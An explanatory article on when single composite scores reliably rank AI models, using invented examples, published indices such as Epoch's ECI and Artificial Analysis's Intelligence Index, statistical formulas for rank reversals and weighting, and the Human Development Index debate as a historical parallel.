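# Single aggregate scores for ranking AI systems: when they are reliable

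## What a composite score is and when a ranking counts as reliable

A composite score is a single number that combines several separate measurements. Economists use composite scores to compare countries, and researchers and companies now use them to compare AI models. Composite scores for AI combine results from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as a hundred programming problems, each marked as solved or not. There are far more benchmarks than most people can follow, and the order of models changes from one to the next. Several organisations therefore combine a selection of benchmarks into one score per model and publish a ranking. Examples are the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI.

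Published rankings do not always agree on which model is best. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index ranked two frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) at the top, with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, had just released its own composite, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, law and software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, but called it bad at software engineering.

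The two firms could get different results without either having made a mistake, because they chose different tasks, and a model that is better at some things and worse at others can come first on one set of tasks but not on another. Fable 5.2's lead was also small. Users can set how much computation these models use on an answer, and the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index only at its maximum setting. At a lower setting, the top models tied at 62.

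### Components, weights and correlation

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to see. Three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Document work | Composite, equal weights | Equal weights, second run | Composite, programming counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 84 | 70 | 74 | 76 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| Birch | 72 | 82 | 68 | 74 | 74.3 | 76 |
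| Cedar | 60 | 64 | 71 | 65 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

Each test is a component of the composite score, and a component's weight is how much it counts toward that score. With equal weights, each test counts for a third and the composite is the average of the three scores. In the last column, programming counts for half and the other two tests for a quarter each. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, while Epoch infers them from the benchmark results. A model's profile is its three test scores reported separately.

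Equal weights do not give the tests equal influence. The mathematics scores span 24 points and the document scores only 6, so mathematics can separate two models by up to 8 points on the composite, while document work can separate them by at most 2. The people who pick the tests therefore also set their effective weights, even if unintentionally, because a test on which all models score about the same hardly affects the order, whatever its official weight.

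Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from -1, where one falls at a constant rate as the other rises, to 1, where both rise at a constant rate. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. In the table, mathematics and the equal-weight composite put the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Their ordinary correlation is a little lower, 0.94, because the models are evenly spaced in mathematics and unevenly spaced on the composite. Programming puts Birch ahead of Alder, which reverses one of the three pairs, so its rank correlation with the composite is 0.5 by Spearman's formula, the usual one. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation in practice, but with dozens of models the same calculation shows how closely the order on one test matches the order on another.

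### Three things "reliable" can mean

Calling a ranking reliable can mean that the score would repeat, that the order doesn't depend on the choice of weights, or that the order holds for the ability the reader cares about. A ranking can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another.

Specialists in testing use "reliability" to mean how closely a score would match if someone measured again with similar tests. AI models' scores do vary, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval around each ECI value, meant to cover the uncertainty in the estimate. It gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The intervals for o1 and o3 don't overlap, so the order of those two looks secure, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval overlaps both. Epoch also refits the whole scale as new results come in, which can shift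 a model's score even when nobody has tested that model again.

Gaps at the top of the Intelligence Index are often a single point. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. One of the nine components, a set of 40 hard physics problems called CritPt, counts for 10% of the index, according to the Artificial Analysis methodology. Four more correct answers on CritPt would add ten points to a model's component score and one point to its index score, enough to close that gap. The effort setting has a larger effect. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 on maximum effort, 52 on medium and 43 on low. The model really does perform worse with less computation, so these differences are not measurement error, but a reader who repeats the test at another setting will get a different score.

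A ranking can also depend on the choice of weights. In the table, Alder leads Birch by two points with equal weights and trails by a point and a half when programming counts for half the score. A comparison is robust if it holds under every set of weights that people consider reasonable. Both of these weightings are defensible, so the comparison between Alder and Birch is not robust.

The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed in a similar way in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis scored both models at 53. Seven weeks later it released version 5 of its index, which added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. GPT-6 Astra now scored 57, while Fable 5.1 scored 49 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), so the tie had become an eight-point gap. This goes further than a change of weights, because the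 components changed too, but the effect is the same for a reader of the ranking, since the distance between the two models depended heavily on an editorial decision about what to include.

The remaining meaning is validity, which is how far a score measures what people use it to judge. Suppose a firm wants a model for programming and picks Alder because it ranks first. The second run in the table confirms the order, and a tenth might well do the same. The score is reliable, but the firm has still chosen the model that scores 12 points lower on programming. Repeating the tests cannot reveal this error, because it comes from using an average of three abilities to judge one of them.

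Real models show the same pattern. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, two points ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch also computes the index for single fields. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by three points, 167 to 164, while in mathematics GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 two points higher on the general index, at 166, but GPT-6 Astra was still ahead of it, tied for first place. The general order of these two models therefore survived a small shift in the scores, but it would still mislead someone choosing a model to write software.

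Two models with the same composite score can differ widely on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Claude Opus 4.6* pages give both models an ECI of 156. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 51% of a set of chess puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 solves 21%. Both score 27% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 66% to 60% on another mathematics benchmark. Chess puzzles may matter to few buyers of these models, but the 30-point difference is visible only in the individual benchmark scores.

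### Dominance

Some comparisons are safe from arguments about weights. Alder beats Cedar in mathematics by 24 points, in programming by 6 and in document work by 3. Alder's lead on any weighted average is the sum of those three leads, each multiplied by its weight:

lead = (weight of mathematics × 24) + (weight of programming × 6) + (weight of document work × 3)

One model dominates another when it scores higher on every component. It then ranks higher under any positive weights, because the gap between the two composite scores is a weighted sum of the component differences, all of which are positive. The same ranking holds for any formula, not just an average, in which a higher component score always raises the composite.

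The ranking can be disputed only for pairs in which neither system dominates the other, and some of these pairs are more open to dispute than others. Alder leads Birch by 12 and 6 points on two tests but trails by 12 on programming. If the other two tests share the remaining weight evenly, Birch overtakes Alder once programming counts for more than about 43%, a weight many people would find reasonable. The order of Birch and Cedar also depends on the weights, since Cedar is 3 points better at document work. But Cedar overtakes Birch only if document work counts for more than about 83%, again with the rest split evenly. Cedar is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a model for documents and almost nothing else, and everyone else can treat Birch's lead as settled.

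If every pair of tests had a rank correlation of 1 and no two models tied, one model in every pair would score higher on every test, and changing the weights could never change the order. When the correlation is imperfect, the order can depend on the weights, and tests disagree considerably about the models near the top of the AI rankings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 of the Intelligence Index with 59 points, but Tom's Hardware reported that it was first on only four of the nine components. On knowledge work it trailed Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all of which ranked below it overall.

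Fable 5.2 came closer to dominance. Anthropic's own results, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, show it beating the other listed models at computer use, simulated robotics and reading charts. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the next best model reached 21.3%. The exception was its Elo rating on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. That rating includes head-to-head comparisons of the work's quality and presentation, and another model scored 1800 to Fable 5.2's 1785. Fable 5.2 beat every rival when the work was graded against a checklist, but the Intelligence Index uses the Elo rating, at a weight of 15%. Because Fable 5.2 has so many large leads elsewhere, the 15-point Elo deficit would change the order only if the weights very heavily favoured AA-Briefcase.

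Dominance is also limited to the tests on the list, whatever the weights. Alder could beat Cedar on all three tests and still be worse at something they don't measure, such as translating Portuguese.

### What the score is for

How much this matters depends on the decision. People who want to track the progress of AI as a whole can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the order of models with similar scores. The best ECI score rose from about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 173 in Epoch's later listings. The uncertainty range around o1-mini is about 5 points wide, small compared with a rise of about 36. But tracking progress does require a scale that keeps its meaning while the underlying benchmarks change. An index on which two unchanged models go from tied to eight points apart in seven weeks is poorly suited to this. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside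 version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

For choosing a product, a score's validity matters most. Artificial Analysis warns that its index "may not apply directly to every use case". The index also leaves out price. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. A buyer also needs to know whether the best model is good enough, which no ranking can establish. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the top two on the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

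Decisions about safeguards are the most demanding. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether it can do a specific dangerous thing, such as break into a computer network, and the model's overall rank is at best indirect evidence of that. An average also lets weakness on one component cancel strength on another, which is harmless in a rough summary but risky when the strong component is the dangerous one. Suppose the programming scores in the table measured hacking skill, and a rule restricted every model with an equal-weight composite above 75. The rule would restrict Alder but not Birch, although Birch scores 12 points higher on hacking. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may likewise score low on its own index despite great ability in their field. It computes a separate Cyber ECI, which draws on many benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

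## How often a correlated score puts the wrong system first

A composite score that correlates imperfectly with an ability ranks some pairs of systems in the wrong order for that ability. If the scores and the ability follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the correlation alone determines the share of pairs ranked wrongly.

### From a correlation to a share of pairs

Suppose that composite scores and programming ability, both measured in standard deviations, are jointly normal across AI models with correlation r. For two models picked at random, let D be the first model's lead over the second on the composite and E its lead in programming, where a negative lead means that it trails. The composite ranks the pair in the wrong order when D and E have opposite signs.

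D and E also have correlation r, since taking differences between independent draws doubles the variances and the covariance alike. E therefore splits into a part that follows D and a part that has nothing to do with it:

E = r × D + √(1 − r²) × Z

Z is independent of D and has the same spread. If D and Z are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. D changes sign across one line through the centre and E changes sign across another, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r), the angle whose cosine is r. D and E have opposite signs in two wedges between the lines. Each wedge takes up arccos(r) out of a full circle of 2π, so together they give

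share of pairs in the wrong order = arccos(r) / π

The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order is a half when r = 0, the same as guessing, and zero when r = 1. In between, it falls more slowly than most people would expect. A correlation of 0.9 still leaves 14% in the wrong order, and 0.99 leaves 4.5%. A share of 1% requires a correlation of 0.9995.

Epoch AI publishes rank correlations between its index and the benchmarks that feed into it, and between pairs of benchmarks. The formula uses an ordinary correlation, r. For normal variables, r is exactly 2 sin(π × rank correlation / 6), and this conversion changes the figures only slightly.

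| Comparison | Rank correlation | r | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and the benchmark closest to it | 0.96 | 0.96 | 9% |
| Index and a benchmark, median | 0.90 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Two benchmarks in the same category, median | 0.79 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Any two benchmarks, median | 0.73 | 0.75 | 23% |
| Two benchmarks in different categories, median | 0.68 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Index and the benchmark furthest from it | 0.46 | 0.48 | 34% |

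A median rank correlation of 0.90 is good enough for many purposes, but it still means that about one pair of models in seven comes out in a different order on the benchmark than on the index. That rate is an average over all pairs. Two models far apart on the index are very unlikely to swap places, while for two neighbours the index predicts the order on the benchmark only a little better than a coin toss.

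### Why the strongest models are harder to order

Most readers of a ranking want to compare the few models at the top, which have similar scores. Correlations are lower within such a group, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If the group has only a fraction u of the original spread in composite scores, its correlation is

r' = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r = 0.9 across all models and a group has 0.3 of the original spread, the correlation within that group is (0.9 × 0.3) / √(0.19 + 0.81 × 0.09) ≈ 0.27 / 0.51 ≈ 0.53. The share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 14% across all models to about 32% within the group.

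The composite is as accurate for each model in the restricted group as it is over all models. Its error in predicting programming ability has a standard deviation of √0.19, about 0.44, in both groups. Over all models, the part of programming ability that the composite does predict has a standard deviation of 0.9, about twice that of the error. In the restricted group, the standard deviation of this part falls to 0.27, which is smaller than that of the error.

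Reducing the spread to 0.3 of its original value is a severe restriction. In a normally distributed group, the top half has about 0.6 of the full group's spread, the top tenth has about 0.41, and only the top hundredth gets close to 0.3. The range of models matters in the same way, although AI models don't form a fixed population. Epoch AI notes that results for METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order, so benchmarks with such a long history tend to show high correlations. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from those of other tests.

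The components of a composite score become even less correlated with each other when people select models by the composite. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on extreme values in correlated data, gives the example of the SAT, an American university admissions test. Mathematics and verbal scores correlate positively across all students, but they can correlate negatively within one school. This happens because the school admits students with similar totals, and among students with the same total, those with higher mathematics scores must have lower verbal scores.

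The size of the effect is easy to work out for two tests that correlate at 0.73. Split each model's results into the average of its two scores and half the difference between them. The variance of the average is 0.865, that of the half-difference is 0.135, and the two are independent. Selecting models with similar averages, with 0.3 of the original spread, cuts the variance of the average to 0.078 and leaves the half-difference alone. The new correlation between the tests is

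(0.078 − 0.135) / (0.078 + 0.135) = −0.27

The two tests now order more than half of all pairs differently. With ten components instead of two, each test has less influence on which systems are selected, and the correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.13 but stays positive. Any two of the tests still order 46% of pairs differently. A reader who looks only at the top of an index may conclude that mathematical and programming abilities are nearly unrelated in AI models, but selection alone could produce that pattern.

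### A repeatable score for the wrong ability

A composite can be highly reliable and still be a poor guide to the ability that someone needs. The usual measure of reliability for a composite is Cronbach's alpha. For k components on a common scale, with an average correlation of c between them, it is

alpha = k × c / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Ten components with an average correlation of 0.73 give an alpha of 7.3 / 7.57, or about 0.96. If the components are interchangeable, alpha is also the expected correlation between this composite and another made of ten new tests of the same kind. The two composites would put roughly 91% of pairs of systems in the same order.

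Now suppose a firm wants a model to deal with upset customers, and this ability correlates at only 0.3 with each of the ten tests. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the relevant formula in a footnote. The correlation of an equal-weight composite with an outside variable is the sum of the components' correlations with that variable, divided by √(k + k × (k − 1) × c). Here that is 3 / √75.7, or about 0.34. The composite therefore orders about 39% of pairs wrongly for the firm's purpose, which is only slightly better than the 40% for any one of the ten tests.

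Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. A hundred of them would raise alpha to 0.996, but the correlation with customer work would only reach 0.35 and the share of wrong pairs would still round to 39%. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each test, and ten tests are enough to remove most of it. What remains is the ability the tests share, which differs from the ability the firm needs. One test that correlated at 0.6 with customer work would get 30% of pairs wrong, so it would serve the firm better than any number of the others.

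Alpha cannot reveal this problem because it is calculated only from correlations among the components. Validating a score for some use requires separately measuring performance in that use.

### The leader on the composite and the leader on a component

Buyers often care more about which model comes first than about how any two models compare, and two correlated measures disagree about first place more often than they disagree about a random pair. A fast serve helps in tennis and height helps in basketball, but Lewis (2015) points out in *Why the tails come apart* that the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. He adds that many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but don't play in the NBA.

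*Why the tails come apart* offers a more general explanation, which doesn't require each case to have a hidden cost, such as tall players being less agile. In its toy model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and count equally. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and around 500 are 3 above. Someone in the larger group has to be one standard deviation more conscientious to be as wealthy as someone in the smaller group, but the larger group is much more likely to include someone extremely conscientious.

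Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes a table in which the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and its approximation for 500 draws gives about 3.03. The richest of the ten cleverest people therefore has an average total of 4 + 1.54 = 5.54, while the richest of the 500 has 3 + 3.03 = 6.03. The richest person overall is probably not one of the cleverest, even though intelligence raises wealth by the same amount at every level.

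In a field of 20 AI models, the composite leader will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the composite. On a component that correlates at 0.9 with the composite, the leader's expected score is 0.9 × 1.87 = 1.68, while the best score on that component is on average 1.87. In a field of 100, the figures are 2.26 and 2.51, so the gap widens as the field grows.

How often the composite leader also leads a component depends on how the models' scores are spaced. If the 20 composite scores are spaced as in an average normal sample of 20, the composite leader is also best on the component about 64% of the time. For a test whose rank correlation with the composite is 0.73, this falls to about 40%. For any correlation below 1, the percentage falls toward zero as the number of models grows. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini 4 Carbon led the Intelligence Index while coming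 first on only four of its nine components.

Someone who has only the composite score should still choose the model that ranks first. *Why the tails come apart* makes the same point about charities. The charity with the best estimate remains the best bet even if it probably isn't the best, because nobody knows which of the others is better. But if a component score for the relevant ability exists, it is worth looking up, since there is a good chance that another model scores higher on it.

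### When the weights matter

The order of Alder and Birch, the invented models from the earlier table, depended on whether programming counted for a third or half of the score. This is compatible with what statisticians have argued for decades, that the choice of weights makes little difference, because their result is about a whole set of systems and many components, while Alder and Birch are two close competitors on three tests.

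The result goes back to Wilks (1938), who proved in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* that, with enough positively correlated variables, almost any two sets of positive weights produce nearly the same composite. Each variable has a part it shares with the others and a part unique to it. The shared part enters the composite whatever the weights are, and the unique parts largely cancel out when there are many variables.

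Dawes tested a similar idea on real predictions. One task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students in Illinois from ten measures, such as aptitude tests and ratings by other students. The best possible weights for those students gave a correlation of 0.69 with their grades. Equal weights gave 0.60, and random weights, with only the direction of each measure fixed in advance, averaged 0.51. When researchers fitted the weights to some students and tried them on others, the correlation was 0.57, slightly worse than with equal weights, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample.

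Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, went further and argued that unequal weights are rarely worth using for prediction. His theorem concerns independent predictors whose ideal weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that using equal weights instead would lose, on expectation, less than 1/96 of the outcome's variance per predictor. That figure is too low, since an even spread of width 0.5 has a variance of 1/48, and Rozeboom notes that Laughlin corrected the theorem in 1978. Using 1/48, three such predictors would on average explain about 81% of the variance with ideal weights and 75% with equal ones. Ideal weights would then put roughly 14% of pairs in the wrong order and equal weights roughly 17%, so Wainer's practical point still holds in this example. Rozeboom's own concern is that the favourable results came from idealised sets of components,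 and that it was unclear what happens when the correlations form a more complicated pattern.

When all the components correlate equally, the effect of changing weights on a ranking can be calculated directly. The last column below shows the results of applying the range-restriction formula to a group with 0.3 times the original spread.

| Components | Correlation between them | Weightings compared | Correlation of the composites | Pairs reversed, all systems | Pairs reversed, similar systems |
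|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.73 | Equal; five count double | 0.998 | 2% | 7% |
| Ten | 0.73 | Equal; one counts for half | 0.97 | 8% | 22% |
| Ten | 0 | Equal; five count double | 0.95 | 10% | 27% |
| Two | 0.73 | 2 to 1; 1 to 2 | 0.97 | 8% | 23% |
| Two | 0 | 2 to 1; 1 to 2 | 0.80 | 20% | 38% |

The top row is the case Wilks had in mind, where the weights hardly matter. They matter more when there are few components, when the correlations between them are low, or when one component makes up much of the total. The correlation of 0.80 in the bottom row is from Dawes, who uses it as evidence that composites are insensitive to their weights. That is fair when the only effect is slightly better or worse grade predictions, but in a ranking, a correlation of 0.80 means that one pair in five changes places.

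In every row, a larger share of pairs reverses when the systems are similar. Even with ten strongly correlated components, giving one of them half the weight reverses more than a fifth of the pairs among similar systems. A publisher can therefore truthfully say that its index as a whole barely changes with the weights, even though the order of its top five models depends on them.

Choosing the components matters more than weighting them, as Dawes also argues. He describes a dispute over which bullet the Denver police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each one. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so the researchers suggested equal weights. Equal weights identified a bullet that was better on all three than the one in use,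 and the city council accepted it. Only eight of the bullets were not dominated by another, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight. The ratings for the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so leaving one out would have changed little. But if nobody had listed stopping power, no weights on the two risks could have made up for the omission.

### If abilities are not normally distributed

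The reversal formula requires only that each scale could be stretched or squeezed so that the two measures become jointly normal. The benchmark scores themselves don't have to follow a bell curve, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models. Strong models can bunch up near 100% as long as their scores still differ. Epoch's rank correlations suit the formula because they don't depend on the shape of the scale either.

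Exact ties are an exception. Once several models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, it no longer orders them, so those pairs are neither right nor wrong. Specialised models are another exception, because a normal distribution underestimates how often a model trained almost entirely on one field is far better at it than its composite score suggests.

A more serious problem is that AI models come in generations. Suppose ten new models all beat ten old ones on two tests, but within each generation the results on the two tests are unrelated. The rank correlation over all 20 models is then about 0.75, and the formula predicts that the tests order 22% of pairs differently. The true figure is 24%, so the normal assumption works well for the whole set.

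It does badly for the new models alone. If we treat them as the top half of a normal population, with 0.6 of the original spread, the range-restriction formula predicts that the tests disagree on about 30% of pairs. They actually disagree on half, because within a generation, scores on one test give no information about scores on the other. The whole correlation of 0.75 came from the difference between old and new models. Real benchmarks are unlikely to be this extreme, but a high correlation over several years of models can hide a much weaker one among the current models. Checking this requires calculating the correlation for the current models separately, and there may be too few of them to estimate it well.

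## The Human Development Index

Economists were ranking countries by composite scores decades before anyone ranked AI models that way. The score they have argued about most is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines measures of health, education and income. These components correlate strongly, and researchers have tested how much the order of every pair of countries depends on the weights given to each component.

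### Before the first Human Development Report

In the 1960s, the usual measure of a country's development was its national income per person, which leaves out how long people live and whether they can read. The United Nations Research Institute for Social Development (UNRISD) wanted a broader measure, and in 1966 Jan Drewnowski and Wolf Scott published a Level of Living Index there, built from measures of nutrition, housing, health, education and other needs. A later team at the institute selected 18 of 73 indicators for a general index of development, choosing ones that correlated well with the others.

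The Physical Quality of Life Index, which Morris David Morris published in 1979, averages literacy, infant mortality and life expectancy, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and leaves out income. Two of the three measures depend on death rates, so health counts for about twice as much as education even though the weights are equal. Morris measured life expectancy from age one to reduce its overlap with infant mortality.

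The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq, who started the UNDP's annual Human Development Report in 1990, wanted a rival to gross national product (GNP). The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who worked with him on the report, recalled in the 1999 edition that Haq thought readers would look respectfully at a long set of tables on health and schooling and then go back to using GNP. To compete, Haq needed a single number that was just as crude but took some account of how people live. Sen doubted that one number could capture anything so complicated.

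Sen's work supplied much of the theory behind the report. He argued that development should mean an expansion of people's capabilities, the things they are able to do and be. That theory doesn't lead to a particular formula, as the World Bank economist Ravallion (2011) points out in *Mashup Indices of Development*. Sen had questioned whether income was the right thing to measure, and he gave no guidance on how much income should be treated as equal to a year of life. Any index that adds the two together sets that trade-off, whether or not its designers discuss it.

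### Two ways of averaging

The UNDP first puts each component on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum:

component = (country's value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Income enters as a logarithm, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts for as much as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, give the two formulas that the UNDP has used to combine the components. From 1994 to 2009 it took the arithmetic mean, and in 2010 it switched to the geometric mean:

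HDI before 2010 = (health + education + income) / 3

HDI from 2010 = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A high score on one component makes up for a low score on another less under the geometric mean than under the arithmetic mean. A country with component scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70, the same as a country that scores 0.7 on all three. Its geometric mean is 0.62, while the other country's is still 0.70, so the uneven country ranks lower.

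With the arithmetic mean, a loss of 0.03 on one component always cancels a gain of 0.03 on another, whereas the geometric mean depends on proportional changes. The uneven country could lose about 0.03 on one of its strong components and make up for it by gaining 0.01 on its weak one, because both are changes of about 3%. Ravallion mentions a proposal by Segura and Moya to judge each country by its lowest component, which would allow no compensation and give the uneven country 0.3 and the other 0.7. Designers of AI scores now also disagree about which mean to use.

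The UNDP switched because critics had complained since the first report that a country could offset terrible health with high income. The change lowered the scores of many African countries, and the economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi objected that it made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for the UNDP's Human Development Report Office that a method should be judged by whether it makes sense, not by which region it makes look bad. He was right about the standard, but the new type of mean did lower African scores. Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, held the data fixed, changed only the type of mean, and found that scores fell sizeably for low-scoring countries, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

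### The price of a year of life

Ravallion objected mainly to what the formula implies about the value of a long life. He calls the HDI a "mashup index", meaning a composite whose designers can choose the components and weights freely because no theory determines the choice. Gross domestic product (GDP) is also a composite, but it weights goods by their market prices, and economists have a theory of when those prices are good weights. The HDI weights its components equally, at a third each, but only after rescaling them, so readers have to work out how the index trades dollars against years of life.

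*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents per person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

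The arithmetic shows where the 51 cents comes from. In 2010, the bounds for life expectancy were 20 and 83.2 years, so an extra year adds 1/63.2 to the health component. The bounds for income were $163 and $108,211, which are 6.5 apart in natural logarithms, so an extra dollar adds 1 / (6.5 × income) to the income component. On the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth the ratio of the two, 6.5 × income / 63.2, or about 10% of average income in every country. On the geometric mean, a gain counts in proportion to the component it adds to, which gives

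value of a year = 0.103 × average income × (income component / health component)

Zimbabwe's average income was about $176, barely above the index's minimum, so its income component was only 0.012. Its health component was 0.43. The ratio of the income component to the health component is about 0.028, which makes the implied value of an extra year of life expectancy 0.3% of income, or about 50 cents. For most rich countries the ratio is close to 1, and an extra year is worth about 10% of income with either the arithmetic or the geometric mean.

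Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011) defended the index for the UNDP in *The HDI 2010*. Ravallion reports their argument that the HDI is not a complete measure of welfare and that no government tries to maximise it alone, so its trade-offs don't express anyone's values. They also said that the low figures for poor countries only reflect the declining weight that the index puts on income as income rises. Ravallion answered that he was calculating the index's own weights, which anyone who uses it as a measure should want to know. He added that the UNDP could not reasonably call the trade-offs irrelevant, because it had abandoned the arithmetic mean out of dislike for them.

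Both sides are partly right about the cause. With the arithmetic mean and the same bounds, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about $18, which is still low because the index uses the logarithm of income. The geometric mean lowers the value further, from $18 to 51 cents. Ravallion's comparison of the richest and poorest countries supports this, since average income differed by a factor of 460 and the value of a year of life by a factor of more than 17,000.

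The 51 cents also results directly from limiting how far strong components can compensate for weak ones. For a very low component to hold down a country's score, a small improvement in it must raise the score a lot, and improvements in everything else must count for little by comparison. Anyone who wants the index to penalise a weak component has to accept some of this imbalance. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) identifies the opposite problem in education, where the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

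Ravallion wanted a milder penalty and proposed an index by Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. With a power of one half, for example, a year of life in Zimbabwe would be worth about $3. His ranking and the official one have a correlation of 0.98, so by the formula for reversed pairs they disagree on about 6% of pairs of countries. Even so, Qatar rose from 38th to third, and New Zealand fell from third to 18th.

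Qatar's jump helps explain why the proposal didn't settle the argument. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. An earlier paper, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, also found that the methods mostly agree and that where they differ, the official ranking arguably fits the index's purpose better. The 2010 formula is therefore good enough for readers who only want to see which countries are doing well, but not for a finance ministry that uses changes in the HDI to choose between a road and a hospital.

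### Testing whether a lead survives other weights

Other critics accept the components but ask how much the ranking depends on weighting them equally. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) devised a test that scores each pair of countries from 0 to 100%.

1. Calculate the leading country's margin on the composite at the original weights. Call it A.
2. Find the component on which the trailing country is furthest ahead, and call that margin B. If the trailing country is ahead on nothing, B is zero.
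3. Divide A by A + B.

The ratio A / (A + B) is the share of the total weight that would have to move to produce a tie, if it were taken proportionally from all the components and given to the one where the trailing country is furthest ahead. Here A is the leader's original overall lead, and B is the trailing country's lead on that component. After a share r moves, the overall lead is (1 − r) × A − r × B, which reaches zero when r = A / (A + B). Giving the same share to any other component would not reduce the lead more.

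Suppose one country scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and another scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.65. With equal weights the first leads by 0.767 to 0.750, so A is 0.017. The second country's only advantage is 0.05 on the third component, so B is 0.05, and A / (A + B) is 0.25. The first country stays ahead until a quarter of the weight has moved to the third component. At that point the third component counts for half, the other two count for a quarter each, and both countries score 0.725.

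Applied to the 2004 HDI, the test separates pairs that look identical in the ranking.

| Pair | Lead on the HDI | Trailing country's best margin | Weight needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | None | No shift is enough |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031, on income | 28% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037, on health | 14% |

Australia's lead over Sweden was the same size as Ireland's lead over Canada. Australia dominated Sweden, and Foster and colleagues call such a lead fully robust. But anyone who thinks health deserves somewhat more than a third of the total weight could reasonably rank Canada above Ireland.

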